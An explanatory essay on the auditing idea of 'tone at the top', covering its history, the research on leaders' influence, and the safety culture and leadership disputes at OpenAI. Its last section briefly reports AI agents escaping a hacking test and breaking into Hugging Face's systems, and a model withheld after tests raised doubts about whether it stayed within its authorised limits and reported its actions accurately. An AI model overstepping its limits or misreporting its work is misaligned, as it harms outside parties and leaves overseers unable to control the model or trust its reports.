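# "Tone at the top" and safety culture at AI companies

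## What "tone at the top" means in auditing and how it became a rule

"Tone at the top" is an auditing term for the attitude towards rules and risk that a company's leaders convey by what they say, do, reward and punish. The idea is that employees watch their leaders to learn which rules count, so the effect of a company's written rules depends largely on how much its leaders respect them. A commission of American accountants and executives established the phrase in 1987. Standard-setters, Congress and federal prosecutors later built the idea into the rules for US companies, and regulators and outside raters now apply it to companies that develop advanced AI.

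The National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting (1987) spent two years studying false company accounts. Five professional bodies of accountants, auditors and finance executives sponsored it, and most people know it as the Treadway Commission, after its chairman James C. Treadway Jr., a former member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US securities markets. The Commission defined fraudulent financial reporting as "intentional or reckless conduct, whether act or ..." that makes financial statements materially misleading, which means misleading enough to matter to an investor. The definition excludes honest mistakes and ordinary embezzlement, since a theft need not make the accounts wrong. The Commission tried to measure how common such fraud was but gave up because nobody could count the undetected cases.

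It did describe how a fraud can grow. A chief executive under pressure to keep sales rising has the shipping department work longer hours before the quarter ends. When that isn't enough, he delays recording returned goods and tells the sales staff to "make the sales stick." Finally, he records revenue on goods that the customer never authorized or that only reached a public warehouse. The longer hours are legal, but each later step comes more easily to staff who have watched the boss take the previous one.

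### Four terms

*Internal control* is the set of processes that give a company reasonable assurance that its reports are reliable, its operations are sound and it obeys the law. A rule that two people must approve every large payment is one small part of it.

Such specific controls operate within a *control environment*, which consists of leadership conduct, structure, authority and staffing. The Washington Office of Financial Management (2026) says in its manual for state agencies that controls are likely to work if managers believe in them and tell employees so, and likely to fail if managers think they are unimportant.

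*Management override* means leaders bypassing a control that everyone else must follow, such as when a finance chief orders a bookkeeper to post an entry without the usual paperwork. It is hard to guard against because the people who can install a control can usually suspend it.

The term *safety culture* comes from nuclear safety, where experts brought it into use after the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986. It refers to the shared habits and beliefs that shape how an organization treats danger in daily work. Risk documents often say "risk culture" instead. Tone is what leaders convey, and it can differ from the culture of the whole organization. COSO, the group that the Treadway Commission's sponsors formed, says in its guidance on the control environment that culture and the control environment shape each other.

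### The Treadway Commission's claim

Congress had already tried to prevent false accounts with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which required public companies to keep accurate books and maintain "internal accounting controls". These controls mostly check routine transactions that lower-level employees handle. Fraud continued, and in the enforcement cases that the Treadway Commission studied, managers had repeatedly overridden the controls. Other frauds relied on estimates and judgements that managers made themselves, which the controls did not cover.

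The Commission therefore also considered the people in charge of the controls. In Chapter Two of its report, it called the tone set by top management "the most important factor contributing to the integrity of the financial reporting process." It argued that a lax tone makes fraud more likely, however impressive the written rules are. The Commission also listed bonus plans and unrealistic budgets among the causes of fraud. Its view that tone matters most was a judgement, since the chapter does not measure the effect of tone against either of these.

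The Commission recommended that top management first set the right tone, by which it meant the overall control environment. Management should then strengthen the accounting department, the internal auditors (employees who check the company's own processes) and the audit committee (the group of directors who oversee the accounts). Tone comes first because a chief executive can undo the rest. A chief accounting officer, for example, is well placed to notice odd figures, but the Commission knew of numerous cases in which the chief executive or another senior manager had pressed that officer to falsify them. The Commission therefore called for the head of internal audit to meet the audit committee in private, and for only directors independent of management to sit on the committee.

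The Commission set out three steps for establishing the tone. Leaders should identify the factors that could lead to fraud, including any specific to their company, assess how much risk those factors create, and design controls that give reasonable assurance of preventing fraud or catching it early. The Commission wanted this to be part of ordinary management, overseen by the chief executive and the finance chief, and expressly did not want to repeat the costly paperwork that many companies had produced after the 1977 Act. The steps also turn an attitude into tasks, so an outsider can check whether leaders have done them.

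Every public company should also write a code of conduct and enforce it. The Commission expected the code to succeed or fail with the behaviour of the top officers and directors, the chief executive above all. It asked for:

- a complaint channel, such as an ombudsman, through which an employee who suspects fraud can reach someone senior enough to act;
- protection from reprisal for employees who use that channel;
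- a yearly review by the audit committee of how management monitors compliance;
- penalties up to dismissal, with no employee exempt.

The proposal was partly self-interested. The Commission pointed out that effective internal action could make reports to government unnecessary, and that companies that failed to protect complainants would encourage calls for a law against retaliation.

The Commission also recommended that the chief executive and the chief accounting or financial officer sign a public report each year, accepting responsibility for the accounts and assessing the company's internal controls. The SEC had proposed a similar report in 1979 but withdrew the proposal a year later after criticism. The Commission said the time for voluntary compliance had passed, but Congress did not agree until fifteen years later.

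### COSO and the control environment

The Commission had also asked its five sponsors to produce common guidance on internal control. They published a framework in 1992 as the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, or COSO. The current edition is *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013). It superseded the original on 15 December 2014, according to COSO's *Internal Control* page, which lists no later edition.

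The revision kept the 1992 definition of internal control and its five components. Its main addition was seventeen explicit principles drawn from the concepts behind those components. COSO also extended the framework's reporting objectives beyond financial reports, which made the framework easier to apply outside accounting.

| Component | What it covers | Number of principles |
|---|---|---|
| Control environment | Leaders' integrity, board oversight, structure, staffing, accountability | 5 |
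| Risk assessment | Clear objectives and the threats to them, including fraud | 4 |
| Control activities | Specific checks, such as approvals, reconciliations and the division of duties | 3 |
| Information and communication | Reliable information, and its passage up, down and across the company | 3 |
| Monitoring activities | Tests of whether all five components work, and reports of failures | 2 |

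An assessor of the control environment looks for a commitment to integrity and ethical values, a board that is independent of management and oversees internal control, clear lines of authority, competent staff, and accountability for control duties. Tone belongs under integrity, where COSO lists four points to check: whether leaders show through their directives, actions and behaviour that integrity matters; whether people at every level understand the standards of conduct; whether the company evaluates individuals and teams against those standards; and whether it corrects breaches promptly and consistently. Speeches by leaders can partly satisfy the first point, but evaluating conduct and correcting breaches require appraisals, investigations and penalties, which leave records.

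Under COSO's rules, a company with a major deficiency in any component or relevant principle cannot call its internal control effective, however strong the other components are. COSO gives the example of a company that has no formal training on its standards of conduct, no process for evaluating individuals against them, and only ad hoc handling of breaches. Although nobody in the example has stolen or lied, management classes the combination as a major deficiency.

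COSO lists management override among the reasons why even an effective system gives only reasonable assurance. An assessor can use the framework to look for a bad tone, but COSO acknowledges that a determined chief executive may still get round whatever the assessor approves.

### After Enron and WorldCom

In 1992, companies did not have to use the framework. The energy trader Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debt in partnerships. Its finance chief ran some of them, and the board had waived the company's code of conduct to let him do so. In 2002, the telecoms company WorldCom admitted that it had booked billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investments. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that summer, and three of its sections directly concern company leaders.

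Section 302 requires the chief executive and the finance chief to certify each annual and quarterly report. They must also state that they are responsible for internal controls and have told the auditors and the audit committee of any fraud involving managers or others with a significant role in those controls. Section 404 requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies the outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. Section 406 requires a company to disclose whether it has a code of ethics for its senior financial officers and to explain why if it has none. The company must also disclose any waiver of the code promptly, so a board could no longer keep a waiver like Enron's private.

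These sections affect tone only indirectly. None of them requires a leader to have the right attitude, and section 406 does not even require a company to adopt a code. But section 404 requires an assessment, which needs criteria, and public companies base their compliance on COSO's framework, according to DLA Piper's *A principles based model for modern governance* (2025). As a result, managers now have to assess the control environment every year.

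Auditors have to judge it as well. The same Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of public companies. The PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007), the standard for audits of internal control over financial reporting, requires the auditor to evaluate the control environment. The auditor must assess whether management's philosophy and operating style promote effective control, whether the company has developed sound ethical values, particularly among top managers, and whether the board or audit committee understands and exercises its oversight role. The auditor also evaluates controls against management override, such as checks on late or unusual accounting entries.

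Fraud by senior management is an indicator of a material weakness, even when the amount is trivial. A material weakness is a gap in a company's controls that creates a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will go undetected. A company with even one material weakness cannot call its controls effective.

The PCAOB is more cautious about tone than the Treadway Commission was. It describes some control-environment controls as having an "important, but indirect" effect on the chance of catching a misstatement. What an auditor learns about the leadership can change which other controls the auditor tests, and how thoroughly, but it cannot replace that testing. The SEC's *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection* similarly names both tone and the effectiveness of internal controls as key factors that can worsen or ease the pressures towards fraud. An amended version of AS 2201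 takes effect on 15 December 2026. It revises the paragraph on planning an audit and adds a new paragraph, but does not change the one on the control environment.

Federal prosecutors examine tone at the top once they suspect a crime. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) lists questions for prosecutors to ask about a company under investigation, partly to find out whether its compliance programme worked or was only a "paper program". They ask how senior leaders, through words and actions, encouraged or discouraged the type of misconduct at issue. They also ask whether managers tolerated greater compliance risks for the sake of revenue or got in the way of compliance staff, and whether their commitment to compliance lasted when it competed with business goals. The same heading covers middle managers, because they either reinforce the leaders' standards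 or let them lapse. Other questions cover whether the company defers or recovers pay after misconduct, rewards ethical leadership with promotion, and disciplines people consistently whatever their rank.

The Department of Justice kept its general approach when it recently reorganized corporate enforcement. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports in *DOJ releases first ever department wide corporate enforcement policy* that, under the 2026 policy, the department still expects companies to run effective compliance programmes and discipline their employees. On 3 December 2026 the department announced separate guidance for companies that develop, deploy or use what it calls "super intelligence" (Department of Justice, 2026).

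### A speech and a promotion

Suppose a company's code forbids recording a sale before the customer has signed. On the last day of the quarter, a regional manager is $2 million short of a $40 million target and makes up the difference by booking unsigned orders. Internal auditors find the orders a month later, and the accountants reverse them. The chief executive then tells an all-staff meeting that the code matters more than any target, but two months later promotes the manager to head of sales.

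An outside auditor would put the speech on file, as evidence that the leadership communicates its standards. The auditor would then want to know:

- when the manager acknowledged the rule in the code, and when the unsigned orders went into the books;
- whether the chief executive had read the internal auditors' finding before deciding on the promotion;
- what penalty the manager received, and whether the company paid the quarter's bonus or took it back;
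- who approved the promotion and what reasons they wrote down;
- how the company had treated junior employees who broke the same rule;
- whether the audit committee heard of the breach, and how anyone who reported it has fared since.

If the file shows that the chief executive knew, imposed no penalty and cited the sales figures as the reason for the promotion, the company has failed to correct a breach consistently and has rewarded the person it should have held to account. Reversing the $2 million does not settle the matter, because under the PCAOB's test the severity of a deficiency depends on whether a misstatement could get through, even if none has, and the manager now supervises everyone who records a sale. The deficiency might still fall short of a material weakness if, say, the finance department independently checks every order for a signature before posting it.

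The promotion outweighs the speech because a chief executive who cared only about the target would have given the same speech, so it does little to help the auditor tell a committed leader from an indifferent one. A *costly signal*, meaning an act that a leader without that commitment would be unwilling to take, would help. Passing over a manager who brings in sales would have been such an act, but the chief executive promoted the manager instead. The rest of the sales staff, who face their own targets next quarter, have seen which choice led to a better job. COSO warns of companies that publish honourable standards their managers do not follow, so that management "sets a different tone than what is expected."

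The inference depends on when the chief executive learned of the unsigned orders. If it was after approving the promotion, the auditor has found a failure to pass information upwards, and what the chief executive did next is more telling evidence.

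## Whether leaders' tone changes behaviour

An auditor who gives a promotion more weight than a speech assumes that leaders' actions influence how employees behave. Researchers have looked for evidence of this in past frauds, experiments with invented companies, data on real companies and hospital trials. Leaders may break the rules themselves, or their attitude may lead other people to break them. Much of the evidence that people cite for the influence of leaders' attitude concerns only leaders' own misconduct.

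### Reviews of fraud cases

The staff of the National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting analysed 119 cases that the SEC had brought against companies and their associates between July 1981 and August 1986. The SEC cited a chief executive, president or finance chief in 66% of them and employees outside management in 5%. The staff could not tell who had taken part in the other 29%. In 45% of the cases the SEC blamed a breakdown of internal controls, but many of these companies had adequate controls that managers had overridden.

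*Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Beasley, Carcello and colleagues, 2010), a later review commissioned by COSO, used the SEC's accounting enforcement releases from 1998 to 2007 and found 347 companies accused of fraud. The SEC named the chief executive in 72% of the cases, the finance chief in 65%, and at least one of the two in 89%, up from 83% for 1987 to 1997.

Both reviews started with frauds and worked backwards, so they cannot show that tone caused the frauds. If 80 of 100 fraudulent companies had a chief executive who pushed hard for results, but so did 80 of 100 honest companies, that pressure would not explain the fraud. Taking part in a fraud is also different from setting a tone. A finance chief who personally falsifies an entry overrides a control without changing anyone else's attitude. The 89% figure is a good reason to guard against executives overriding controls, but it is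 weak evidence that a lax chief executive makes the sales staff lax.

Relying on SEC cases also affects who appears in the sample. Beasley and colleagues acknowledge that the SEC has limited resources and may favour cases it expects to win. Most of the accused neither admitted nor denied guilt. A 2018 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, cited in the accounting magazine Strategic Finance, attributed close to 70% of financial statement frauds to people below the executive level. For example, a former chief accounting officer at the housebuilder Beazer Homes received a ten-year sentence over a seven-year fraud. Prosecutors did not charge the chief executive or the finance chief, though both had to return some of their pay.

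Beasley and colleagues compared companies that the SEC had accused of fraud with similar companies it had not, and the two groups' boards looked much alike. Audit committees in both groups had about three members and met nearly four times a year. In the 1990s the accused companies had more managers on their boards, but that gap disappeared after the stock exchanges changed their listing rules.

Other differences remained. The fraudulent companies were more likely to change auditors between their last clean accounts and their last false ones (26%, against 12% of the comparison companies over the same period). Most of those changes came after the fraud had begun, so the fraud may have caused them. The fraudulent companies were also more likely to disclose related-party transactions, which are deals with insiders such as directors or their relatives (79% against 71%). Beasley and colleagues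 suggest that such deals may reflect on management's integrity, but they were almost as common at the comparison companies. The comparison included no direct measure of tone.

### Chief executives against middle managers

In an experiment published in Strategic Finance, researchers put people in identical situations and changed only the leader to find out whose tone matters. Most employees rarely meet the chief executive, and participants in a 2010 study by the Center for Audit Quality, an auditors' organization, thought first-line supervisors had more influence on employees' ethical judgement.

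The 110 participants were 86 graduate accounting students with some full-time accounting experience and 24 members of a professional body for management accountants. Each played the controller, or head accountant, of a product line that had missed its first-quarter earnings target while competitors had met theirs. The chief executive told the product lines to improve their results, and either ruled out cutting corners or said it might be necessary. The controller's immediate boss, the product line director, then took one of the same two positions.

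Participants had to recommend a depreciation period for the company's equipment. Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over its expected years of use, so a longer period means a smaller expense each year and a higher reported profit. The company used eight years. The researchers told participants that the company could probably justify ten, and that readers of the accounts would struggle to spot the change unless they read the footnotes closely.

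The table applies the average answers to equipment that cost $800 million and will be worth nothing at the end of its life. The yearly expense is the cost divided by the number of years.

| Who accepts cutting corners | Average life chosen (years) | Yearly expense ($ million) | Gain in yearly pre-tax profit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing policy, before any change | 8.00 | 100.0 | 0 |
| Neither | 8.41 | 95.1 | 4.9 |
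| Chief executive only | 8.94 | 89.5 | 10.5 |
| Middle manager only | 8.38 | 95.5 | 4.5 |
| Both | 8.48 | 94.3 | 5.7 |

Even when both bosses opposed it, participants lengthened the estimated life enough to add $4.9 million to profit, so disappointing results were enough to change the estimate. When only the chief executive accepted the practice, participants added another $5.6 million, a statistically significant difference. When only the middle manager accepted it, there was no statistically significant difference.

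The researchers concluded that accountants pay more attention to the chief executive than to middle managers. The last row makes that conclusion less secure. If tone worked as simple permission, participants with two permissive bosses should have chosen the longest life, but they chose a significantly shorter one than those with only a permissive chief executive. The chief executive's acceptance added 0.53 years when the middle manager objected and an insignificant 0.10 years when the middle manager agreed. The researchers suggest two explanations but tested neither. Participants may have assumed that a willing director would find the money elsewhere, for example by cutting advertising, or they may have resisted because the whole chain of command favoured cutting corners.

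The design probably also understates the middle manager's influence, because a real supervisor sits nearby and writes appraisals, while the manager in the scenario was described in only a few lines. A ten-year life was arguably defensible, so the experiment measured willingness to shade an estimate rather than to commit fraud.

### Kind and harsh finance chiefs

*Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things* (Rose, Rose and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 65 practising Dutch controllers and 69 executive MBA students played a division's controller. Some read about a finance chief who pushes aggressively to meet analysts' profit forecasts, yells at employees in the hallways and considers firing those who miss their targets. The others read about one who does not push, wants employees to make good decisions and praises them when they do.

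Participants then decided whether to give staff leftover company mugs and shirts, which broke a minor rule, and how much to set aside for warranty claims on a new product. The division had made $42 million before the warranty expense and needed $40.5 million, so it would hit its target only if the expense was $1.5 million or less. To get candid answers, the researchers asked what other controllers would do, on a scale from −3 (record $1.5 million or less) to +3 (record $2 million or more). A lower score meant more misreporting.

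The average was −0.91 under the kind finance chief and −0.14 under the harsh one. These averages cover only the 94 participants who chose to give away the merchandise, because the researchers wanted to know whether breaking a small rule makes people readier to break a large one. Half of all participants made the gift decision first and half made it second, and the order turned out to matter a great deal:

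| | Kind finance chief | Harsh finance chief |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty decision first | −0.78 | −0.92 |
| Gift decision first | −1.11 | +0.67 |

Among people who made the warranty decision first, tone made almost no difference. The overall gap comes from 24 participants who had just broken a small rule under a harsh boss and then predicted honest accounts. Rose and colleagues suggest that people distort the accounts to help a leader they like, and that a harsh leader makes someone who has just broken a rule more alert to harm.

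The way participants were selected weakens the result. They read about the finance chief before they decided on the gifts, so his manner could have affected who broke the rule and entered the analysis. Under the kind finance chief, 27 people in the warranty-first group entered the analysis, compared with 18 in the gift-first group. The groups may therefore have differed in more than their assigned conditions.

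A larger problem is that neither finance chief expresses any view about false accounts. The descriptions vary kindness and earnings pressure together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, and they do not vary honesty at all. A finance chief can insist on honest estimates gently, or by shouting at anyone who fudges them. The chief executive in the depreciation experiment openly accepted or rejected cutting corners, which is much closer to what the Treadway Commission meant by tone. The results of Rose and colleagues do not refute the Commission's claim, but they do count against treating a pleasant manner as evidence of a good tone.

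Auditors seem to judge the risk of fraud partly by the finance chief's tone. In a second experiment, about 80 senior auditors from two of the four largest accounting firms read the same case, in which the controller had already recorded the low figure of $1.5 million. On a scale from 0 to 7, they rated the risk of fraud at 5.19 under the harsh finance chief and 4.01 under the kind one. The controller's decision on the gifts had no effect on their ratings. Rose and colleagues see a serious mismatch between what auditors fear and what controllers do. The mismatch may be smaller than they suggest, since the auditors were rating the risk of fraud anywhere in the company and the controllers were predicting a single estimate.

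### Written values and perceived ones

In *What's wrong with the treadway commission report?*, Brief, Dukerich and colleagues (1996) tested the Treadway Commission's remedy of a written code of conduct. In three studies, they put executives and controllers in hypothetical situations involving fraudulent reporting. Many misreported, and neither a code, nor their personal values, nor the combination made a significant difference. However, participants in such studies have never seen the company punish anyone under its code, so the finding is stronger evidence against written codes than against the influence of tone.

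*The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2015) compared the values that companies proclaim on their websites with employees' opinions of their managers. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports that 85% of the companies had a section on their values, most often naming innovation and then integrity, and that these values had no correlation with profitability. *The Value of Corporate Values* (2011), an early draft by the same economists, found that advertised values did not correlate with those that the company's own managers held.

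Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales measured perceived values using employee surveys by the Great Place to Work Institute. Companies performed better where employees considered top managers trustworthy and ethical. Klein (2013), in *Guiso, Sapienza, and Zingales on Corporate Culture*, points out that the data cover a single period and so cannot show which came first. A profitable company can more easily keep its promises to staff. Employees may also think better of their managers because the company is doing well, a halo effect that the economists tried to separate out. The outcome studied was business performance, so even a proven causal link would not show that employees of trusted managers commit less fraud or have fewer accidents.

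### Executives' private conduct

In *Executives' "Off-The-Job" Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk*, Davidson, Dey and Smith (2012) examined what executives do outside work instead of using opinion surveys. They treated legal infractions as a sign of disregard for rules, and ownership of luxury goods as a sign of extravagance. In a later overview of this research, Dey (2022) mentions infractions as minor as traffic tickets, and the prices of executives' homes and cars.

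Chief executives and finance chiefs with a legal record were more likely to commit fraud. Accounting Today's *Executives’ Off-the-Job Behavior Could Indicate Fraud* reports that, in a 2011 version of the study, fraud was about 120% more likely at companies whose chief executive had a record. If the rate were 1% under chief executives with clean records, it would be 2.2% under those with a record, so a board that dismissed everyone with a record would mostly dismiss honest people. This result again concerns leaders' own conduct.

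The finding on luxury goods comes closer to tone. Extravagant chief executives were no more likely than frugal ones to commit fraud themselves, but other insiders at their companies were, and unintentional reporting errors were also more likely. This is what we would expect if a leader's attitude spreads. But these companies also tended to appoint extravagant finance chiefs, give executives more share-based pay that rewards misreporting, and monitor management less closely while the chief executive was in charge. Davidson and colleagues treat these as changes in culture, which would make them the way a chief executive's attitude takes effect, but they could equally be separate causes. Chief executives are not assigned to companies at random, and an inattentive board might both hire an extravagant one and fail to notice fraud lower down. Dey reports that the same private habits are also associated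 with insider trading and other risky business activities, but those links have just as many possible explanations.

### Senior managers on hospital wards

Accidents are more like the hazards of AI than false accounts are, because nobody has to intend them. Many hospitals in the United States and Britain try to improve safety through walk-rounds, in which senior managers visit a ward, watch the work and ask staff what could go wrong. Enthusiasm for the practice exceeded the evidence for it. *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around* (Tucker and Singer, 2013) describes an earlier study of seven hospitals, only two of which kept the programme going for three years. Those two reported better staff perceptions of safety, but the study gave no results for the other five.

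Tucker and Singer ran a randomized trial in which 24 hospitals, drawn from a random sample of 92 US hospitals, ran walk-rounds for 18 months from January 2005, while the rest served as controls. Senior managers such as the chief executive and the chief nurse each spent 30 minutes to two hours observing work in the same area. They also held open meetings with its staff, then met to decide which problems to fix. Twenty hospitals completed the programme in at least two areas. Hospitals identified an average of 19 problems per area and acted on 11.

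Nurses rated on a five-point scale, before and after the programme, whether quality and safety were improving. Ratings in areas where managers did walk-rounds fell by 0.17 points relative to the same kinds of area in control hospitals, after adjustment for differences such as hospital size and a low starting score. Hospitals refused to share their accident records, so the trial cannot show whether patients came to more harm. The ratings may have fallen because nurses noticed more hazards after managers asked about them.

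The average concealed wide variation, and Tucker and Singer looked for the actions that went with better ratings:

| What leaders did | Change in nurses' ratings (5-point scale) | Did researchers assign it at random? |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the walk-round programme | −0.17 | Yes |
| Made a senior manager responsible for seeing problems fixed (all problems against none) | +0.79 | No |
| Chose easy problems to solve (all solved problems against none) | +1.00 | No |
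| Solved the most serious and frequent problems | No significant difference | No |
| Made more visits | −0.04 per visit, on weak evidence | No |

The two large gains compare extremes, and few hospitals would move from one to the other. Tucker and Singer link the full 0.79 gain to a one-standard-deviation increase in responsibility, a typical amount of variation between areas. This appears to be a slip, because they measured responsibility as a share of problems, so 0.79 would be the gain from going from none of the problems to all of them. One standard deviation was 23 percentage points, which gives a gain of about 0.18, roughly enough to cancel the programme's average harm. The same calculation for easy problems gives about 0.27. That estimate rests on only 24 areas in eight hospitals, and better-run areas may have been quicker to fix things anyway.

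In one of the most improved areas, a medical and surgical ward, the medication room was too small for two nurses to work in at once. Senior managers watched them struggle and agreed with the staff to move the medication room to a larger space. The average rating rose from 3.6 to 4.7. In an emergency department at another hospital, the manager spent a whole meeting asking staff to prioritise their problems, but the department solved none of them. Its rating fell from 4.4 to 3.0. Tucker and Singer suspect that asking for ideas raises expectations, and that staff resent the exercise when nothing follows.

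A later review that Singer co-wrote gave similar results. According to Relias Media's *Popularity of safety walks surges*, the best-designed studies of walk-rounds found little or no improvement. Hospitals did better where many senior leaders took part, staff already felt able to speak up, and someone followed up on the problems. Senior managers are usually better placed to follow up than a ward's own staff, because they control budgets and can get other departments to change how they work.

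## Leaders' words and actions at OpenAI and Anthropic

Outsiders know about the leaders of AI companies mostly from former colleagues, who often left on bad terms, and from what the companies publish about themselves. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both have long public records. An insider's account can show that something happened, and sometimes how, but not how often it happens. How far to trust it depends on what the insider could see, what interest they had, and how the company replied.

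These critics mostly talk about candour, priorities or safety culture rather than "tone at the top", and it is easy to merge three separate complaints:

- Leaders were not candid with the people who were supposed to oversee them.
- Leaders ranked products above safety.
- Leaders sincerely chose a method (release a system, observe what goes wrong, repair it) that the critic thinks too risky.

A chief executive who misleads the board is close to what the Treadway Commission feared, because directors cannot check what they do not know about. But an honest chief executive who spends heavily on safety may still be wrong to believe in releasing AI systems and fixing problems afterward. Replacing that person would change little if the successor believed the same thing.

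### Sworn testimony about Sam Altman

In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board said he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board," as Field recounts in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (2026). He returned within days, and two of the directors who had voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

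Toner said a few weeks later that the dismissal was about a lack of trust and not about AI safety, according to Fortune (2023). In May 2024 she gave more detail, saying that Altman had lied to other directors to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI answered that an independent review had found the board's decision "was not based on concerns regarding product safety or security," in a statement quoted by Fortune (2024). This largely agrees with what Toner had said about the reason for the dismissal, but it does not address her claim that Altman lied.

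More evidence came in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit went to trial. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a rival, xAI, accused Altman of abandoning the nonprofit's mission. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) and *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) cover most of the testimony about Altman's conduct.

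| Witness and former role at OpenAI | Testimony | Reasons for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner, director | A "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight | Lost her seat when Altman returned |
| Ilya Sutskever, co-founder | Confirmed writing a 2023 memo to the board that described a "consistent pattern of lying" | Later regretted his part and signed a letter for Altman's return |
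| Mira Murati, chief technology officer | Altman told different people opposite things and undermined her | Now runs her own AI company |
| Shivon Zilis, director | The board voiced "extreme concern" that ChatGPT came out without any word to it | Works for a Musk company and has four children with him |

Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, reports that Murati also said Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had excused a new model from the company's deployment safety board, which reviews models before release. If he knew that was untrue, he was attempting management override of a safety control. Murati heard the statement herself, but whether it was a lie or a mistake depends on what the lawyers had told him. The documents she produced do not settle the matter, and in Field's view they "mostly confuse her own story."

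The witnesses broadly agree, but they did not reach their views independently. Toner said the dismissal began partly with Sutskever confiding his concerns. Sutskever's and Murati's evidence is harder to attribute to a grudge, because both wanted Altman to stay once the company was in danger. Murati thought OpenAI was close to "completely blowing up", and Sutskever said he signed the letter to keep it from being destroyed. Rosie Campbell, another former employee, told the jury she backed Altman's return because she expected that her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. The staff's support for Altman is therefore weak evidence that they trusted him.

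Altman denied the charge under oath. He spoke of "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The trial did not decide who was right, because the jury found after two hours that Musk had sued too late and the judge accepted that finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

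This testimony is the best support for the complaint about candour. It contains much less about whether Altman's conduct changed how other people behaved, which is the central claim about tone. McCauley did say in a deposition that a "culture of lying and culture of deceit" had trickled down from Altman, but she was judging the staff as a board member.

### Safety staff who left

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time. He did not accuse anyone of lying to him. As the head of a safety team, he was well placed to see which requests the leadership granted. However, he soon joined Anthropic,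 a competitor. His post also named no specific decisions, such as a refused budget or a launch date that cut a test short, so outsiders cannot check his claim.

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team until he resigned in October 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic. He wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error" but that this approach no longer works as AI grows more capable. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him describing his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. Robinson wants AI companies to adopt the layered backups and slow planning of nuclear power plants, so that one person's mistake cannot lead to disaster. He also complained that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next", which is partly a criticism of its priorities, but he mainly objected to its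 reliance on trial and error.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. These measures may be good, but several look like repairs made after something has gone wrong, which is the approach Robinson objects to. The case for that approach is that nobody can list an AI system's faults in advance. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that the company's large training runs "are experiments, and we are sometimes surprised by their results." Trial and error is reasonable as long as people can recover from the worst surprise, and Robinson no longer believes they can.

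OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers the same month. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports the company's claim that they had mishandled sensitive information and broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports that the researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, dispute the company's account and accuse it of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

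Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while raising a real danger. An auditor would ask for the written rule, a record of what the three researchers shared, and evidence of how the company treated anyone else who had shared similar things. Without those records, the case does not firmly support any of the three complaints. The researchers wrote that they feared the way the company communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. It could have that effect on the remaining staff even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals.

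### Delays and the case for slowing down

OpenAI has also made decisions that put safety ahead of speed. In the summer of 2026, its AI agents escaped a hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that the company then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to secure its training systems. OpenAI held back some larger runs for longer, restarted one of them on 28 August, and delayed parts of the development and release of its next model, GPT-6 Astra.

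The post gives no figure for the cost of this, and smaller-scale work resumed after the two weeks. A leader who cared little about safety might also have stopped work for two weeks after the company's software broke into someone else's, perhaps only because lawyers advised it. Holding back the larger runs until they met stricter safety requirements is better evidence of commitment to safety than the two-week pause.

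Later in September OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Internal tests had raised doubts about whether the model stayed within its authorised limits and reported its actions accurately, and the company confirmed the decision (Geo News, *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns*, 2026). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026). This time the company acted on a test result, before the model had reached customers. However, the decision also made commercial sense, since few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did.

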